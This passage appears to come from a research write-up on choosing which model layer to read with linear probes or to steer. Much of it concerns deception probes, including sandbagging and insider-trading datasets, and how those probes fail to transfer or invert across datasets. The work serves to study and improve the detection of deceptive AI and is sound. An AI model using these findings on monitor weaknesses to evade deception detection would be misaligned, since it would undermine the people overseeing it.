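The last column shows the usual behaviour-blind rule, which fails badly on sequences. The trained probe was over 93% accurate at every layer, so its most accurate layer was a poor guide to where to steer. The logit lens does better because it applies the same output layer through which steering affects the answer, so some of the agreement between the lens and steering is built in. A version of the lens trained to read intermediate layers more accurately was usually worse at choosing where to steer. For arithmetic, it picked a layer where steering slightly lowered the probability of the target answer.

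The geography match also depends on which layers are considered. The result leaves out the last layer, where the logit lens is known to behave oddly. If that layer is included, the logit lens selects it, and steering there achieves 0.1% of the best effect.

The best layers for predicting behaviour could be quite different from the best layers for steering it. A small neural network recovered the next item of a sequence from layer 5 in 91% of cases, but steering halfway through the model had no effect on sequences. An analyst who only wants to predict the answer could use a layer where steering doesn't work.

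Billa's test of refusal is closer to the behaviours that interest probe builders, because refusing involves more than a single token. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, how accurately the refusal direction separated 40 harmful from 40 harmless prompts correlated across layers at 0.945 with the effect of steering. This supports choosing the layer on concept labels, but Billa steered at only eight layers. Steering had almost no effect at four of them, all early, so the correlation mainly shows that later layers worked better than very early ones.

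### Choosing a layer without labels

If concept labels can point to the wrong layer, an analyst might try to choose the layer without them. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) chose layers using only the shape of the activations. They still trained their probes on whether the model's own answers were correct, so the study is about prediction, and only its layer choice is label-free.

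Their measure is intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions needed to describe how the activations vary. For each activation, they find the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the activations fill a space of $d$ dimensions evenly, the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$ follows

$$P(\mu > t) = t^{-d}, \qquad t \ge 1,$$

so ratios close to 1 indicate a high dimension. Wang and colleagues estimate $d$ at every layer and take the first peak. They skip a peak if the dimension climbs steadily over the next few layers and ends up higher. Their reasoning is that the first peak reflects the meaning of the text, and a later one the model's preparation of the next word.

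The table compares this rule with choosing the layer whose probe has the lowest loss on labelled validation data. The figures are average AUROCs on test data.

| Model and task | First effective peak | Lowest validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, question answering | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, question answering | 0.853 | 0.846 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, summarisation | 0.608 | 0.591 |
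| Mistral-7B-Instruct, summarisation | 0.771 | 0.712 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, question answering | 0.706 | 0.711 |

The rule uses no labelled validation examples, so matching one that uses about 1,000 is a good result. But Wang and colleagues devised it after examining how intrinsic dimension varied across layers, apparently on the same benchmarks, so its results on them may be somewhat optimistic. They also looked ahead seven layers in most models and three in the smallest. Simpler label-free rules did worse. Choosing the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension, for example, gave only 0.684 for Llama on question answering.

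The choice of token mattered more than the choice between these two rules. Reading the last token of the first sentence, instead of the last token of the whole answer, raised Llama's average on question answering from 0.725 to 0.875. Llama often repeated or contradicted itself after giving an answer.

An analyst could compute intrinsic dimension on the 60 scenarios' own activations and stay blind to the behaviour scores, because the calculation doesn't use them. But with so few points, each estimate would have a standard error of at least 13%, which could create false peaks. Several thousand similar unlabelled prompts would be better. The rule is still untested for deception and for probes trained on concept labels.

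*LayerNavigator* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2025) ranks layers for steering by two properties, called discriminability and consistency. It computes both from activations already collected to build the steering vectors, so it needs no extra data. Sun, Peng and colleagues use the ranking to choose several layers to steer at once, where trying every combination is impractical, and they report better control than with existing strategies. This result does not establish which layer best predicts what an unsteered model will do.

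### A deception probe on new datasets

Researchers often borrow a layer from earlier work, as happened in one test of deception probes. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 with a probe at layer 22 of Llama-3.3-70B. Another researcher recalculated nine of the published values from the released scores and got exactly the same results, then trained new probes on five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Layer 22 is 27.5% of the way through an 80-layer model, so the researcher read each of the five models at 27.5% of its depth.

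The researcher used three of the original datasets: role-playing, insider trading, and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). The 70-billion-parameter model had written all the responses, and the smaller models only processed them. In each model, the researcher trained one probe per dataset, using activations averaged over the response, and tested it on the other two datasets. This gave 30 transfer tests.

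Before running these, the researcher recorded a pass mark of 0.94 AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on held-out role-playing dialogues. A single split had given scores from 0.88 to 0.97 depending on the random seed, because the validation set held only about 17 honest dialogues, so the researcher switched to five-fold cross-validation. This gave 0.9365, just under the mark. The researcher disclosed the miss and continued, partly because the score rose with model size in the Llama family, from 0.863 to 0.908 to 0.936, which suggested the code was working. With 84 honest and 203 deceptive dialogues, an AUROC near 0.94 has a standard error of about 0.014, four times the shortfall. The miss is therefore not evidence that the probe was broken, and the pass mark was too precise for the data.

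Transfer failed far more clearly. The probes' average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from their own dataset, but 0.468 on the other datasets. When trained on role-playing and tested on sandbagging, they consistently scored the deceptive responses as more honest, with AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273 across the five models and standard errors of at most 0.016. The other 25 transfer tests still averaged only about 0.52, so this inversion does not explain the general failure.

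Reversing the sign would give AUROCs of about 0.73 to 0.84, but the analyst would need labelled sandbagging examples to know to reverse it. A probe trained on sandbagging itself scored at least 0.99 in every model, even the smallest, which suggests that the task has an easy shortcut. The role-playing data are free-form dialogues, while the sandbagging data are multiple-choice answers, so the probes may have responded to format or style.

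### Could another layer have repaired it?

The transfer test used one layer per model, so it can't directly show whether the best layer for a concept is the right one for behaviour. Kumar tried to test this directly with three other deception datasets and Gemma 3 models of 12 and 27 billion parameters. Kumar first tested each probe at the best layer for the dataset it was trained on, then retrained it on the same data at the best layer for the target dataset. The average transfer AUROC fell from 0.711 to 0.663 in the smaller model and from 0.602 to 0.574 in the larger one. Kumar concluded that transfer was poor because the datasets have different directions, not because of the layer.

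However, the starting averages of 0.711 and 0.602 do not match Kumar's individual transfer results, which average 0.575 and 0.418. Measured from those lower values, retraining at the target's best layer would have raised the averages by about 0.09 and 0.16. Whichever starting averages are correct, the retrained probes still scored far below their nearly perfect results on their own datasets, so changing the layer this way did not fix the poor transfer.

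Kumar also did not search for the layer where transfer works best. The target's best layer is the one where a probe trained on the target data scores highest, but scores vary so little across layers that this choice is largely arbitrary. On the factual questions, probes at every layer beyond 30% of the depth had an AUROC above 0.996. When Kumar resampled the data for the 4-billion-parameter model, the interval for the best layer ran from layer 1 to layer 32 of 34.

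Another of Kumar's results suggests that layers that tie on concept data can differ greatly on a harder test. Kumar asked the models to answer in eight styles, such as a pirate's or a robot's. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the ordinary probe averaged 0.485 over these styles at layer 27, and about 0.92 at layer 34 in a later experiment. Kumar attributes the difference to the change of layer. But the score for the 4-billion-parameter model also rose, from 0.76 to 0.91, with no reported change of layer, so something else probably differed between the experiments too.

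Changing the layer can also remove an inversion and still leave a useless probe. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, one lie-detection probe was far below chance at layer 22 and near chance at layer 4. In a separate analysis of 2,000 deception probes, the design of the system prompt accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than the choice of layer did. More varied training data would probably have helped the role-playing probes more than a different layer. When Kumar added four of the eight styles to the training data, the average AUROC on the other four rose from 0.92 to 0.98 in both models tested.

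No one has tested role-playing probes from every layer on sandbagging. Kumar could not test sandbagging because the models almost never underperformed on request, leaving at most one usable example per model. With activations saved from every layer, running all the probes on the sandbagging responses would take little extra work. Any layer whose probe did well would then need testing on new responses.

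### What the alternatives cost with 60 scenarios

An analyst worried that layer 14 is the wrong layer can use some of the scenarios to choose a better one. The table shows how this affects the final test. The interval applies if the test gives a correlation of 0.34.

| Scenarios for choosing | Scenarios for testing | 95% interval around 0.34 | Smallest significant correlation | True correlation detected 80% of the time |
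|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0.09 to 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 40 | 0.03 to 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 30 | 30 | −0.02 to 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.49 |

Holding back 20 scenarios to choose a layer makes the interval a little over a fifth wider. To have the same chance of a significant result, the chosen layer needs a true correlation about a fifth higher than that of the blind layer, layer 14. If layer 14's true correlation is 0.34, the chosen layer's must be about 0.41.

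The analyst could instead name two or three layers in advance and test them all on the 60 scenarios. In the running example, layers 12 to 19 nearly tie on the concept pairs, so a blind rule might be to take the most accurate layer (14) and the last tied layer (19), because later layers are closer to the output. With a Bonferroni correction, the smallest significant correlation is 0.29 for two layers and 0.31 for three, the same threshold as for one layer tested on 40 scenarios.

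Averaging the scores from layers 14 and 19 needs no correction, because it produces a single probe. The table compares each plan's chance of a significant result for three possible pairs of true correlations. It assumes that the two layers' scores and errors each correlate at 0.9.

| Plan | Layer 14: 0.15, layer 19: 0.46 | Layer 14: 0.34, layer 19: 0.46 | Both 0.34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test layer 14 on all 60 | 21% | 76% | 76% |
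| Choose on 20, test on 40 | 86% | 83% | 58% |
| Test both on all 60, with correction | 93% | 94% | 73% |
| Average the two, test on all 60 | 69% | 91% | 78% |

Testing both layers has little downside when they are equally good and prevents most of the missed effects when one is better. It works better than splitting the data in all three cases because every scenario counts towards the test. The analyst should report both correlations, because reporting only the higher one would reintroduce some selection optimism, about 0.02 if the layers are equally good.

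The comparison favours naming layers in advance because the useful layer, 19, is one of the two named. In a real model, the useful layer could be neither of them, whereas holding back 20 scenarios allows a search over all 32 layers. A max-statistic permutation test also covers every layer, and it uses all 60 scenarios. Its threshold in the running example was about 0.33, and it would detect a true correlation of 0.46 at least 88% of the time. This test is better than holding back 20 scenarios for finding out whether any layer predicts deception. Holding back data is worthwhile when the analyst also needs an unbiased estimate for the chosen layer.

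Combining layers may help when no single layer is reliable. Nordby, Pais and Parrack (2026) found that the best layer for detecting deception varies across models and tasks, and that single-layer probes fail completely on some kinds of deception. Combining probes from several layers raised AUROC by 29% on an insider-trading test and by 78% on the Harm-Pressure Knowledge test. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so a 78% rise means the single-layer probe scored at most about 0.56, which is close to chance or worse. Nordby and colleagues also found that the deception direction rotates gradually from layer to layer, which they think explains why several layers together do better than one.

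A combination is blind only if the analyst sets its weights without behaviour outcomes, for example by weighting every layer equally or fitting the weights on concept pairs. Fitting 32 weights to 60 behaviour scores would risk more overfitting than choosing one layer. Equal weights can dilute a good layer with a useless one. If layer 14 had a true correlation of 0.34 with deception and layer 19 had none, their average would correlate at 0.17. The chance of a significant result would then be 26%, compared with 67% if the analyst tested the two layers separately.
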